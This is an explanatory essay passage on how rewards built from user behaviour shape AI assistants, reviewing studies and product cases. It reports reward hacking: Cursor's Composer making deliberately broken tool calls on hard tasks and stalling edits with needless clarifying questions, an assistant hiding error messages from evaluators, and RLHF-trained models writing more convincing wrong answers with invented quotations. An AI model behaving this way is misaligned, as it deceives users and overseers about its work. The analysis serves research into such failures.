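Choosing the responses most likely to get a reply made the chatbot more provocative, and people did not like the result any better. Pang and colleagues suggest that controversial messages may goad users into answering again. Picking the most probable of 20 candidates without user feedback (second row) left controversy roughly unchanged, so the rise to 24.5% probably comes from the reward. Most of the increase in questions and other requests for information, however, appeared even without that feedback. Choosing responses by predicted joy halved the share of controversial ones, and the crowd workers liked the results.

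Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, tested rewards on Chai, an app on which people chat with invented friends, mentors and fictional characters. Their continuation label gives 1 to a response if the user sent at least K more messages after it, and 0 otherwise. With K = 1, only the last response in a conversation gets 0. The label therefore counts one response in every conversation as a failure, even when the user was satisfied. If someone asks one question, gets a perfect answer and leaves, that answer is labelled 0.

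A second label came from Chai's retry button, which replaces a response with a new one. A response was labelled 0 if the user pressed the button and 1 if not, so silence counted as success when a user read a response and left. The researchers trained reward models on each label, and on a third that required both continuation and no retry. The chatbot generated four candidate responses and sent the one with the highest score. Separate groups of new users tried each version for 30 days.

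| Label that the reward model predicted | Change in average conversation length | Change in retries | Change in users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| User does not retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

Using the continuation label lengthened conversations most, but using the retry label brought back about twice as many additional users while hardly lengthening conversations. Even on a platform built for entertainment, a longer conversation was a poor guide to whether people wanted to return. In other tests, Irvine and colleagues raised average conversation length by up to 70%. They also found that an artificial one-second delay shortened conversations by 3%, so a continuation label can penalise a response for something unrelated to its wording.

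Neither research group measured correctness, which hardly applies to small talk with a fictional character. For an assistant that answers factual questions, a continuation reward can also favour incomplete answers, because users often leave once they have a complete answer and may have to ask again if they don't.

### One robot, three rewards

In *What you reward is what you learn*, Song, Okafuji and colleagues (2026) report a field experiment that compared three rewards on the same talking robot. The robot stood next to the floor map of a Japanese shopping mall for 12 days, mainly to give directions, and used a GPT-4 model to compose its replies. It had six speaking styles, which combined three speeds (slow, normal or fast) with two levels of detail (concise or detailed).

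In each condition, the robot learned from one of three definitions of success:

- *Rating:* the visitor gave the encounter at least six out of seven on a tablet.
- *Closure:* the conversation ended with a goodbye or thanks.
- *Persistence:* the visitor and the robot each spoke at least twice.

Under the closure reward, a visitor who walked away silently counted as a failure, even if the directions were perfect. Three of the researchers watched the encounters live and decided by majority vote whether closure or persistence had occurred.

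The robot chose its style using *Thompson sampling*. The program counted each style's successes and failures and used the counts to estimate which success rates were plausible. Before each encounter, it drew one plausible rate at random for each style and used the style with the highest draw. Draws varied widely for styles with little data, so the robot still tried those styles occasionally, while it gradually stopped choosing styles that kept failing. Each condition had about 480 encounters, including a short initial phase in which the robot tried every style.

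| Reward | Style the robot used most | Style with the highest success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Normal speed, detailed (50.0% of encounters) | Normal speed, concise (63.3%) |
| Closure | Normal speed, concise (30.8%) | Normal speed, concise (39.2%) |
| Persistence | Slow, concise (42.4%) | Fast, detailed (59.8%) |

The results differed most for fast, detailed speech. Under the persistence reward, it succeeded in 70 of 117 encounters, and the robot used it a quarter of the time. Under the closure reward, it failed in all eight trials, and the robot almost stopped using it. Song and colleagues suggest that long answers give visitors more to ask about and make a clean ending less likely.

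Other differences were too small to rank the styles. Under the closure reward, fast, concise speech succeeded 38.6% of the time, nearly as often as the leading style. Under the persistence reward, slow, concise speech was within a fraction of a percentage point of the leading style. The conditions also did not all run at the same time, so the mix of visitors may have varied. The experiment gives good evidence that the definition of success changes what a system learns, but weaker evidence about which style is best under each definition. None of the three rewards depended on whether visitors found the shop they were looking for.

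### Cursor's real-time training

The most detailed company account of training on user behaviour is *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026). It describes how Cursor trains Composer, its model that reads a programmer's files, runs commands and edits code, on the behaviour of people using it for their own work.

Each cycle starts with a *checkpoint*, a saved version of the model, that Cursor has deployed to users. Software in the editor records how they respond. Cursor collects billions of tokens from these interactions, converts the users' responses into rewards and uses the rewards to update all of the model's weights. It then runs the updated model on a set of tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to look for serious regressions. If the results are good, it deploys the new checkpoint. A cycle takes about five hours.

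Frequent deployment keeps the logged actions close to those the current model would take. This matters because each update assumes that the actions came from the model now in training. If they came from a much older version, the update may keep pushing the model towards a behaviour after it has stopped being useful. The rewards are still noisy, and Cursor needs large batches of interactions to make progress.

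Cursor used the method to improve Composer 1.5 and compared versions on live users. The model's edits remained in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and response time fell by 10.3%. The first two measures count silence as success, because the model scores better when nobody removes an edit or objects during a session.

An edit can remain because it works or because nobody has found the fault. *Will It Survive?* (2026), a study of code by AI agents in open-source projects, makes this point and examines why and when the code was later changed. If agents' code survived only because its defects took longer to appear, bug fixes should make up a larger share of later changes. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) found no sign that agents' code needed more defect fixes than human code. This offers some reassurance about using the persistence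 of edits as a measure, although a count of bug fixes also misses undiscovered bugs.

#### Broken tool calls

Composer acts through *tool calls*, which are structured instructions to read a file or run a command. Cursor's software cannot carry out an invalid call, and Cursor originally discarded training examples that contained one. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never bring a negative reward.

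If attempts with broken calls are discarded, training can teach a model to break its calls, mainly on hard tasks. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure, and the model has a 20% chance of completing a task. The average reward for a genuine attempt is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. A discarded attempt does not change the weights, which in the simplest form of this training has the same effect as a reward of 0. Training therefore makes genuine attempts less likely, and broken calls gain some of the lost probability. On a task with a 70% chance of success, the average reward for a genuine attempt is 0.4, so training makes genuine attempts more likely and broken calls less likely.

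Jackson and colleagues fixed the problem by including broken tool calls as negative examples. In the calculation above, a broken call would then earn −1, which is worse than any attempt with some chance of success.

The error amounted to dropping sessions that had no usable judgement. This is harmless only if the model cannot influence which sessions the company drops. If it can, it may raise its average score by moving its failures into the dropped group.

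#### Clarifying questions

Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made. A bad edit could lower the reward, but asking a clarifying question instead left no edit to penalise, so Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking questions. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, so some increase in questions was welcome. But because of a quirk in the reward function, the incentive to put off edits never reversed, and the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply if nobody had stepped in. Cursor's staff noticed the change through monitoring and modified the reward function to stabilise the editing rate. They did not publish the new formula.

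A reward of 0 for inaction makes sense only when inaction does the user little harm. Cursor's code completion model also receives a reward of 0 when it suggests nothing, and the rule works as intended there because the programmer did not ask for a suggestion and can keep typing without one. A Composer user, however, has asked for a change to the code, and an unnecessary question leaves that request unmet.

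### Whether real users make cheating harder

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that training on live products increases the risk of reward hacking, since the model can exploit any flaw in how the company collects data or computes rewards. But they argue that real users also make it harder for reward hacking to go unnoticed. In a simulated task, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and nothing outside the benchmark exposes it. Real users are less forgiving because they are trying to get work done. If the reward captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model, and each attempt at cheating reveals a flaw in the training setup.

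Both of Cursor's examples fit the argument fairly well. A broken tool call leaves a failure in the log, and a programmer who asked for an edit can see that none was made. Someone at Cursor could find each problem and correct the reward.

The argument fails for errors that users do not notice. Suppose Composer writes a program that runs but adds up some invoices incorrectly. The programmer glances at the output, keeps the code and sends no complaint, so the reward is high and training makes similar code more likely. Cursor reported that it typically receives feedback within an hour of an edit, so an accountant who finds the discrepancy a month later will not affect the label. In the earlier example, policy B would produce two bug reports per 100 sessions and policy A five, although B makes more than twice as many errors. For the same reason, training can reward agreeable answers that leave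 a user's mistake uncorrected.

The argument therefore depends mostly on its condition that the reward truly captures what users want. People who ask for an invoice program want correct totals, but the measures Cursor reported capture whether they keep the code, whether they complain and how long they wait. The tests before each deployment offer some protection because they do not depend on a user noticing a fault. They can block a checkpoint that does badly on the tested tasks, but they do not correct the labels on millions of live sessions.

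The contrast with simulated training is also weaker than the argument implies. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on simulated coding tasks, with rewards for correctness, brevity and good engineering practice. There too the model picked up unwanted habits, such as writing long passages of reasoning into code comments or doing everything through the terminal. The developers noticed these habits by monitoring the model during training, without relying on user complaints, and added further rewards to discourage them.

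Jackson and colleagues expect that as Composer takes on tasks that last for hours, users will respond less often but will judge a finished piece of work instead of a single edit, which should make each judgement clearer. This would help with visible failures, such as a missing feature or a program that crashes. Faulty invoice totals could still go unnoticed, and a longer task gives the programmer more code to check before trusting the totals.

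## Why the reward can favour fast but wrong answers

Users can also leave before they receive an answer. Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning, search the web or run code before replying, which can take from a few seconds to several minutes. The log shows when a user gives up during this wait, but it looks the same whether the user believed a wrong answer or received a correct one. A company that counts abandoned requests as failures and believed answers as successes therefore penalises slow answers much more reliably than wrong ones.

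### A model of waiting and noticing

A simple model shows how large this bias can be. Suppose a waiting user is equally likely to leave in any given second. The probability that the user is still there after t seconds is then exp(−t/T), where T is the average time that users are willing to wait. Suppose also that users notice a wrong answer with probability d, the detection rate, and complain whenever they do. The proxy reward is 1 if the user stays for the answer and does not complain, and 0 otherwise. If a share e of the answers is wrong, the average reward is

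exp(−t/T) × (1 − e × d)

The first factor is the share of users who stay for the answer. The second is the share of those users who do not complain.

The following figures are invented. T is 200 seconds, so about 14% of users leave within half a minute, and users notice 25% of errors. A fast policy answers from memory in 3 seconds and is right 70% of the time. A slow policy checks its facts first, takes 30 seconds and is right 90% of the time. Their average rewards are:

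- Fast: exp(−3/200) × (1 − 0.3 × 0.25) = 0.985 × 0.925 ≈ 91%
- Slow: exp(−30/200) × (1 − 0.1 × 0.25) = 0.861 × 0.975 ≈ 84%

The next table shows where the points come from. Because of rounding, some totals are off by one.

| Per 1,000 sessions | Points each | Fast policy | Slow policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| User leaves during the wait | 0 | 15 | 139 |
| Correct answer | 1 | 690 | 775 |
| Wrong answer, user complains | 0 | 74 | 22 |
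| Wrong answer, user misses the error | 1 | 222 | 65 |
| Total reward | | 911 | 839 |

The slow policy gives 85 more correct answers, but the fast policy gives 157 more wrong answers that users believe. Each of those earns one point, the same as a correct answer, so the fast policy scores 72 points higher.

Setting the two rewards equal gives the detection rate at which the preference flips:

d = (0.985 − 0.861) / (0.985 × 0.3 − 0.861 × 0.1) ≈ 59%

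Users would have to catch about 59% of errors before the reward favoured the slow policy. If they caught every error, the reward would equal the share of sessions in which the user received a correct answer, and the bias would disappear.

The assumption that everyone who notices an error complains is generous. Only complaints lower the reward, so the 59% applies to errors that users report. If half of the users who notice an error leave without complaining, as in the earlier example, users complain about only 50% of errors even if they notice every one, and the fast policy still earns more reward.

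Patience matters as well. With the detection rate fixed at 25%, the reward and the number of correct answers point to different policies across a wide range of values for T:

| Average time users will wait (T) | Users who leave within 30 seconds | Policy with the higher reward | Policy that delivers more correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 107 seconds | More than 24% | Fast | Fast |
| 107 to 513 seconds | 6% to 24% | Fast | Slow |
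| Over 513 seconds | Less than 6% | Slow | Slow |

A company could avoid the problem in this example by scoring only sessions in which the user saw an answer. The slow policy would then win by 97.5% to 92.5%. But the reward would no longer favour prompt answers. It could even favour long delays on difficult questions, because likely failures would drop out of the average when users left, much as they did when Cursor's Composer made broken tool calls.

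### How training follows the reward

Training changes a model in small steps instead of choosing between two finished policies, so what matters is whether a little more work raises the reward. Let the error rate e(t) fall as the model spends more time on an answer. The logarithm of the average reward is

−t/T + log(1 − d × e(t))

Differentiating this with respect to t shows that one more second raises the reward only if it lowers the error rate by more than

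(1 − d × e) / (d × T)

For the share of users who receive a correct answer, exp(−t/T) × (1 − e), the corresponding threshold is (1 − e) / T. With an error rate of 20% and the other figures as before, the thresholds are 1.9 percentage points per second for the reward and 0.4 for correct answers. Between 3 and 30 seconds, accuracy in the example rises by an average of 0.7 points per second. The extra time therefore increases the share of users who receive a correct answer but lowers the reward.

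Suppose that the error rate halves with every 17 seconds of work, which fits both policies. The time that maximises the reward then depends heavily on how many errors users catch:

| Errors that users notice and report | Time with the highest reward | Accuracy at that time |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 seconds | 66% |
| 50% | 11 seconds | 78% |
| 75% | 21 seconds | 85% |
| 100% | 28 seconds | 89% |

At a detection rate of 25%, every second of work lowers the reward. Training would push the model to answer even faster than the fast policy, towards instant answers with 66% accuracy.

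The penalty for diverging from the starting model limits how far training shifts the assistant towards fast answers. If a model has two ways of answering, the best policy under that penalty multiplies the original odds between them by exp(difference in reward / β). Before training, the assistant in the example looked up the pharmacy's closing time in three cases out of ten. If answering from memory gets 0.072 more reward on average, as in the example, and β is 0.05, the odds in favour of memory rise by a factor of 4.2. The assistant would then look up the time in about one case in eleven.

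A model can save time by reasoning less, skipping checks such as a web search or a test run, or writing a shorter answer. Training reinforces whichever responses happen to be quicker, so the model does not need to represent the user's impatience to learn this behaviour.

Laboratory experiments with *length penalties*, rewards that favour shorter output, show what sustained pressure of this kind can do. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on mathematics problems. A program checked every answer, and the reward combined correctness with a term that depended on length. Before training, the model solved 88.8% of the problems on a standard test. One run went as follows:

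| Training step | Accuracy | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.8% | 5,553 |
| 400 | 87.8% | 2,879 |
| 600 | 76.0% | 1,598 |
| 800 | 65.4% | 1,005 |
| 1,200 | 65.8% | 901 |

Over the first 400 steps, the model halved the length of its output and lost one percentage point of accuracy. After that, accuracy collapsed. The same happened in three of the other four runs that compared different length terms, and the four runs that collapsed ended with accuracies between 60% and 66%. The fifth kept an accuracy of 84.4% while using 59% fewer tokens. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) likewise reports that simply adding a length penalty to a correctness reward often makes a model worse.

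A length penalty is more consistent than the impatience of real users, so these runs may exaggerate the speed of the decline. But every wrong answer in them lost the reward for correctness. Training on user behaviour discourages errors much less, because most of them may not reduce the model's reward.

Shorter visible answers can also remove a chance to correct errors. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) tested this by challenging models' answers to multiple-choice questions and limiting the length of the next reply. The small model Qwen3-4B corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers on a general-knowledge test when limited to 96 tokens, and 43.2% when limited to 1,024. Accuracy after the challenge fell by 1.3 points with the short limit and rose by 5.7 points with the long one. The study imposed these limits during the test, so it shows an effect of brevity but not whether users' behaviour would teach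 a model to be brief.

### When speed is a real benefit

Favouring speed is sometimes right. When users have little time, a late answer may be useless, as with a code suggestion that appears after the programmer has typed the line. In the waiting model, the fast policy delivers more correct answers if average patience is below 107 seconds.

Extra reasoning can also be wasted. In *To Think or Not to Think*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had three Qwen3 models answer the same mathematics questions repeatedly, then grouped the questions by how often a model solved them. The length of a model's reasoning made little difference to accuracy on questions it solved more than 75% of the time, or on those it solved at most 25% of the time, because it usually failed the latter however long it reasoned. Length mattered mainly for the questions in between. On these questions, accuracy was highest when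 the reasoning was about as long as in the model's correct attempts, or slightly shorter, and fell when it was much shorter or much longer.

Training the smallest of the models to be brief improved its accuracy on some questions that it had previously solved only 25% to 50% of the time. According to He and colleagues, longer responses often added unnecessary steps that led the model away from a correct solution. But when a larger model was trained with the same reward, its reasoning became shorter at first and later grew longer again, mostly in wrong answers.

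He and colleagues then built a reward that adjusts to each question. During training, the model writes a group of answers, and the program compares the accuracy of the shorter half with that of the longer half. For that question, the reward favours shorter answers if the shorter half is more accurate, favours longer answers if the longer half is, and ignores length if there is no difference. One model trained this way used 37% fewer tokens than before, and the method raised accuracy on a competition test by up to four percentage points over ordinary reinforcement learning. The method needs a record of which answers are correct, which a chat log does not provide.

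Companies also report improvements in speed and quality together. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) states that GPT-5 with extended reasoning outperformed the earlier o3 model while producing 50–80% fewer tokens, and Cursor's live training made Composer faster while more of its edits remained in the code. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, in October 2025 the company began sending conversations that showed signs of acute distress to a fast model instead of a reasoning model, after finding that an updated fast model handled them just as well.

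### How people react to waiting

The waiting model assumes that delay drives users away. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) provides the largest field evidence on delay in chat assistants. It uses data from compar:IA, a French government website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and compare the answers. Simply comparing fast and slow answers would mislead, because difficult questions take longer and slower models are often better. The study therefore uses delays caused by congestion. On some days a provider was busy, and the same model took longer than usual to write answers of the same length.

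In 324,029 conversations, doubling the wait lowered the chance that a visitor asked a second question by about 1.3 percentage points, from an average of 23%. The drop came mostly from very long waits. The chance of a second question hardly changed across the fastest 80% of conversations, where typical waits ranged from 10 to 40 seconds. It was 3.6 points lower in the slowest tenth, where the typical wait was 111 seconds, than in the fastest tenth.

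Chen and colleagues found a similar effect in 4.4 million ChatGPT replies from WildChat. These replies were much quicker, and most of the drop in follow-up messages came at a different point, between the fastest tenth and the next. The overall effect was again modest, with users 2.2 percentage points less likely to send another message after a reply in the slowest tenth than after one in the fastest.

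The compar:IA data contain only completed answers, so these figures cannot show how many visitors left during the wait, and they do not provide a realistic value for T. Like the one-second delay on Chai, they do show that a continuation label would penalise slow answers.

Waiting had no clear effect on which answer visitors preferred. The estimated effect of doubling the wait on an answer's chance of winning ranged from a loss of 5.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.4. Slower answers got slightly worse thumbs ratings. When an answer took about 2.7 times as long as expected, the thumbs-up rate was 0.26 percentage points lower, from a base of 6.0%, and the thumbs-down rate was 0.26 points higher, from a base of 2.8%.

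An answer can win fewer votes when its full text appears instantly. To save money, compar:IA sometimes reused a stored answer to a repeated question, and the whole text filled the screen in a fraction of a second. Chen and colleagues compared 265 texts that visitors had judged both when they appeared gradually and when they appeared at once. The same text won 57% of its decisive votes with the gradual display and 29% with the instant one. Visitors were also seven percentage points more likely to call the instant version incorrect. A company training on those votes would have mistaken an effect of its display software for a judgement on the answer. The penalty does not necessarily apply to a model that starts quickly and shows its text word by word, as most assistants do.

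In a controlled experiment reported in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt et al., 2026), 240 people completed three writing or advice tasks with an assistant that waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds before each reply. The delay did not measurably change how many prompts people sent or how often they copied text. The same model wrote every reply, but people rated the replies' thoughtfulness at 5.76 on a seven-point scale after 2-second waits, 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20 seconds. Of the 140 participants who noticed a delay, about 31% took it as a sign that the assistant was thinking.

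The participants were paid to finish their tasks, so they had little reason to leave, and the steady behaviour that Tan and colleagues observed is weak evidence about abandonment in ordinary use. A few participants did report sending fewer prompts to avoid the delay. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) studied conversations with animated characters instead, and found that longer delays made people less engaged and less willing to talk to the character again. People also judged the slower characters less competent.

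Together, the experiments suggest that waiting puts users off, but how much depends on the product and the measure. They give less support to the exponential formula's assumption that users leave steadily from the first second. If people tolerate waits of up to 40 seconds and leave only after much longer ones, a 30-second answer would lose few users, and the reward could favour the slow policy even at a low detection rate. A company can measure this tolerance in its own logs, which record when users leave during a wait, but it can't measure the detection rate that way.

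### ChatGPT's model router

There appears to be no published case of a company's model learning to give fast, wrong answers because it was trained on abandonment data. Outsiders would find it hard to establish such a case, since companies seldom publish their rewards or the accuracy of live answers. The nearest documented cases are product decisions about how much reasoning users would get.

In August 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5 with a *router* that sent each ChatGPT request either to a fast model, which handled most questions, or to a slower reasoning model for harder ones. OpenAI said it trained the router continuously on real signals, including when users switched models, how often they preferred a response, and measured correctness. The first two signals can penalise slow answers, because an impatient user may switch to the fast model or prefer its answer. Measured correctness favours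 the reasoning model on questions where reasoning helps, but OpenAI did not explain in its announcement how it measured correctness or how much weight it gave it.

The router greatly increased the use of reasoning models. Within three days of the launch, the share of free users who used one on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of subscribers to the paid Plus plan had risen from 7% to 24%, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (quoted in Willison, 2025). Most of the new users had presumably never chosen a reasoning model themselves.

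Four months later, OpenAI removed automatic switching to the reasoning model for free users and for subscribers to Go, its cheapest paid plan. In its *ChatGPT Release Notes* for 11 December 2025, OpenAI said it did this "to maximize choice". These users would get the fast GPT-5.2 Instant by default but could still select the reasoning model from a menu. If they selected it as rarely as free users had before the router, most of the increase would have disappeared.

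WIRED reported another reason for the rollback, as summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. A source familiar with the matter told WIRED that the router had reduced daily active users because reasoning models could take minutes to answer complex questions. OpenAI told WIRED that feedback showed free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience. It kept the router for Plus and Pro subscribers and said it might bring the router back for free users once the technology had improved.

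If the source is right, the waiting model applies to a whole product. Daily active users fall when people dislike waiting, but may not fall when they believe a wrong answer. However, the claim comes from one unnamed person, and cost is another plausible explanation. Reasoning models cost more to run, and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* interprets the change mainly as a way to save money. Cost and impatience both favour the fast model, so the rollback alone cannot show which mattered more. There is also no public evidence that the router had learned to avoid reasoning; the reported problem was that it used slow models.

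In January 2026, OpenAI reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on answers in its Standard and Light settings because it had "observed users prefer faster responses". It also reduced the time for the longer Extended setting by mistake, and restored it on 4 February. OpenAI said it adjusts these settings through experiments that balance answer quality against speed, but it did not say which user behaviour it had observed or whether accuracy had changed.

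According to OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), by August 2026 free users had a newer default model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and a button that gave it more time to think. Plus and Pro subscribers could set the amount of thinking with a slider. In an internal test on financial, medical and legal questions, Luna's responses were about 62% less likely to contain a factual error than those of the earlier GPT-5.5 Instant. A default that favours speed can therefore become more accurate as models improve. The comparison does not show how many more errors Luna would avoid if users pressed the button. Leaving the choice to users also has a limit, because they must recognise which questions need more thought before they see the answer.

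### Claude Code's lower effort setting

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, gives a more detailed account of trading reasoning for speed. Users had complained over the previous weeks that the company's coding assistant, Claude Code, seemed to be getting worse, and Anthropic traced the complaints to three product changes. All three were meant to save time or words, though none involved training a model on abandonment or any other user behaviour.

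The first change concerned *effort*, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts. For some users, Claude Opus 4.6 at high effort thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks, so the company made it the default on 4 March. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added notices and an easier way to change the setting, but most people stayed on medium. After more complaints, Anthropic restored high effort as the default on 7 April and called the earlier change "the wrong tradeoff".

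A company looking only at behaviour might have drawn the opposite conclusion from the same events, because delays had fallen and most users had kept the new setting even after seeing notices about it. Keeping a default is also an unclear signal, since users may like the setting or may not have connected it with the quality of their results.

On 26 March, Anthropic tried to make old sessions resume faster. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, the software was supposed to delete Claude's earlier reasoning once. A bug made it do so on every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users saw Claude forget things, repeat itself and make odd decisions. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

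The last change was a length limit. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to write a lot, so on 16 April Anthropic told it to use no more than 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final response, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. Anthropic later ran a wider set of tests, removing one line of the instructions at a time, and one test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The company withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

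The decline was hard to spot. Each change affected a different group of users at a different time, so the combined effect looked like a general, inconsistent deterioration. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first could not easily distinguish the reports from normal variation in user feedback. Its staff did not initially reproduce the problems in their own use or in standard tests. Two unrelated experiments also hid the bug during testing, and finding its cause took more than a week.

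Anthropic credits users who sent reports through the product's feedback command or posted examples its engineers could reproduce. Programmers are well placed to make such reports because they can run the code and compare it with the tool's output from the week before. Even so, the lower effort setting remained the default for almost five weeks. Someone who asks a chat assistant when a pharmacy closes has no earlier answer to compare with the new one, and would be unlikely to notice that the assistant had stopped looking up the closing time.

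## What models learn when users cannot see the errors

A company could ask users to rate each answer so that it doesn't have to interpret their silence, but users can judge only what they can see. Someone who is wrongly told that a pharmacy closes at eight may press thumbs-up before discovering the error. Training on ratings therefore rewards answers for looking correct as well as for being correct.

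### Correctness and appearance in a rating

A simple model separates the two. Suppose that a share v of users check the answer, for instance by running the code or phoning the pharmacy, and approve it only if it is correct. The others approve it if it looks right. Let c be the share of answers that are correct and a the share that look right, and suppose that wrong answers look right as often as correct ones. The share of answers that users approve is then

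v × c + (1 − v) × a

If a share v of users check answers and the rest judge by appearance, raising the share of correct answers by one percentage point raises approval by v points, while raising the share that look correct by one point raises it by 1 − v points. Fewer users check answers that are harder to check, so training on those answers rewards appearance more.

Suppose 20% of users check the model's answers. The model can improve its ratings by looking up facts, or by writing more confidently and adding precise details it has not verified.

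| | Correct | Look right | Users approve | Wrong answers approved, per 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 80% | 78% | 192 |
| Looks up facts | 90% | 80% | 82% | 64 |
| Writes more confidently | 65% | 90% | 85% | 252 |

Confident writing gets the highest approval but contains the most errors. Looking up facts would get more approval than writing confidently only if at least 29% of users checked the answers.

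Confident writing also lowers the detection rate. In this example, users notice an error if they check the answer or if it looks wrong. They notice 36% of the original model's errors but only 28% of the confident model's. The earlier calculations used a fixed detection rate, but training on approval can reduce it.

### When the evaluator sees only part of the work

Assistants that run programs or search the web do much of their work out of the user's sight. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses the effects of training on human judgements in such cases. In its model, an evaluator sees only a record of the work, such as a log, and estimates the work's value by inferring what probably happened. If engineers treat these judgements as though the evaluator had seen everything, training maximises the estimated value instead of the true value.

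The evaluator may overestimate some pieces of work and underestimate others. Lang and colleagues compare the policy with the highest estimated value to the policy with the highest true value, and define two ways in which the former can go wrong:

- *Deceptive inflation:* the evaluator overestimates the work by more on average, and its estimated value is higher.
- *Overjustification:* the evaluator underestimates the work by less on average, but its true value is lower.

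They prove that at least one of these failures must occur if neither policy is best by both standards and the same events always produce the same record. The proof uses the fact that estimated value minus true value equals average overestimation minus average underestimation. This difference is larger for the policy that looks best, because its estimated value is higher and its true value is lower than those of the truly best policy. It must therefore have more overestimation, less underestimation or both. "Deceptive" here describes the effect on the evaluator's beliefs and does not imply intent by the model.

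Their example of deceptive inflation is an assistant that tries to install CUDA, software for running calculations on graphics cards, and can keep error messages out of the log. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all attempts fail. A success is worth 2 points, a failure with a visible error −1, a failure with a hidden error −2 and no attempt 0. If the log does not mention CUDA, the evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure and a 90% chance that the assistant never tried, and so values the log at −0.2.

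| What the assistant does | Evaluator's average estimate | True average value |
|---|---|---|
| Tries and leaves errors visible | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tries and hides errors | 0.9 | 0 |
| Does not try | −0.2 | 0 |

Training on the evaluator's judgements would teach the assistant to hide errors. The evaluator could prevent this only by estimating at least a 50% chance of a hidden failure whenever the log was empty.

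In the example of overjustification, the assistant installs NumPy, a Python library whose installation normally leaves an empty log when it succeeds. The assistant can produce a long report instead, which the evaluator would rather not read. Suppose a quiet success is worth 2 points and a success with a report is worth 1.5. An overly suspicious evaluator who thinks an empty log has only a 60% chance of meaning success values it at 1.2, so training favours the report even though the quiet installation is better. Too much trust in empty logs would instead encourage hidden errors.

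Engineers can improve on standard training if they know what the evaluator saw and believed. In Lang and colleagues' simulations, a method that used this knowledge found the best policy in three of four cases where standard training had failed, although they attributed one of the three to luck. But more ratings cannot resolve every ambiguity. A successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant switched off error messages, so engineers cannot learn from the ratings how much the evaluator would object to switching them off.

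### Wrong answers that became more convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training for approval makes errors harder for real people to notice. They used two small models, now several generations old. One answered two-choice questions about a long passage and argued for its answer, and the other wrote short programs.

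The researchers designed the training rewards to imitate human judgement. For the reading task, they used reward models trained either on people's evaluations of similar arguments or on general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programming task, they based the reward on whether a program passed the two simplest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had shown that people usually test a program on a few simple inputs.

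Forty-five people then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgements. The last two columns use only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so that the comparison covers the same problems.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval, in percentage points | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
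|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, evaluations of similar arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. In the first, the detection rate fell from 59% to 35%.

The evaluators' comments suggest why they made these mistakes. Before training, the reading model's answers sometimes supported one option at the start and the other by the end. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented quotations and statistics were more believable. Incorrect programs from the original model typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but some from the trained model passed all of an evaluator's three to five tests. The trained model's incorrect programs were also harder to read. Evaluators spent slightly longer on its programs,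 558 seconds compared with 540 for the original model's, so a lack of effort does not explain their mistakes.

Later work weakened the case that ordinary training caused these results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found in the code that the reward models for the reading task never received the passage, so their scores could reflect whether an argument was plausible but not whether it was true. The model in training received so little of each passage that about 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. According to Chandna and colleagues, the original study's first author explained that human judges in earlier research had not seen the whole story either.

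Chandna and colleagues reran the setting with general preferences, using a newer model that reasoned before answering and giving both it and the reward model the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the passages short again, accuracy stayed close to guessing. They did not repeat the human study or rerun the programming task, where the software had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

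The 2024 experiment is therefore weak evidence about training with well-informed raters. It is more relevant to live products, where users often have nothing like the passage to check an answer against. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute the general danger, and note that training on user feedback has already caused this kind of problem in production.

### Actions that users never see

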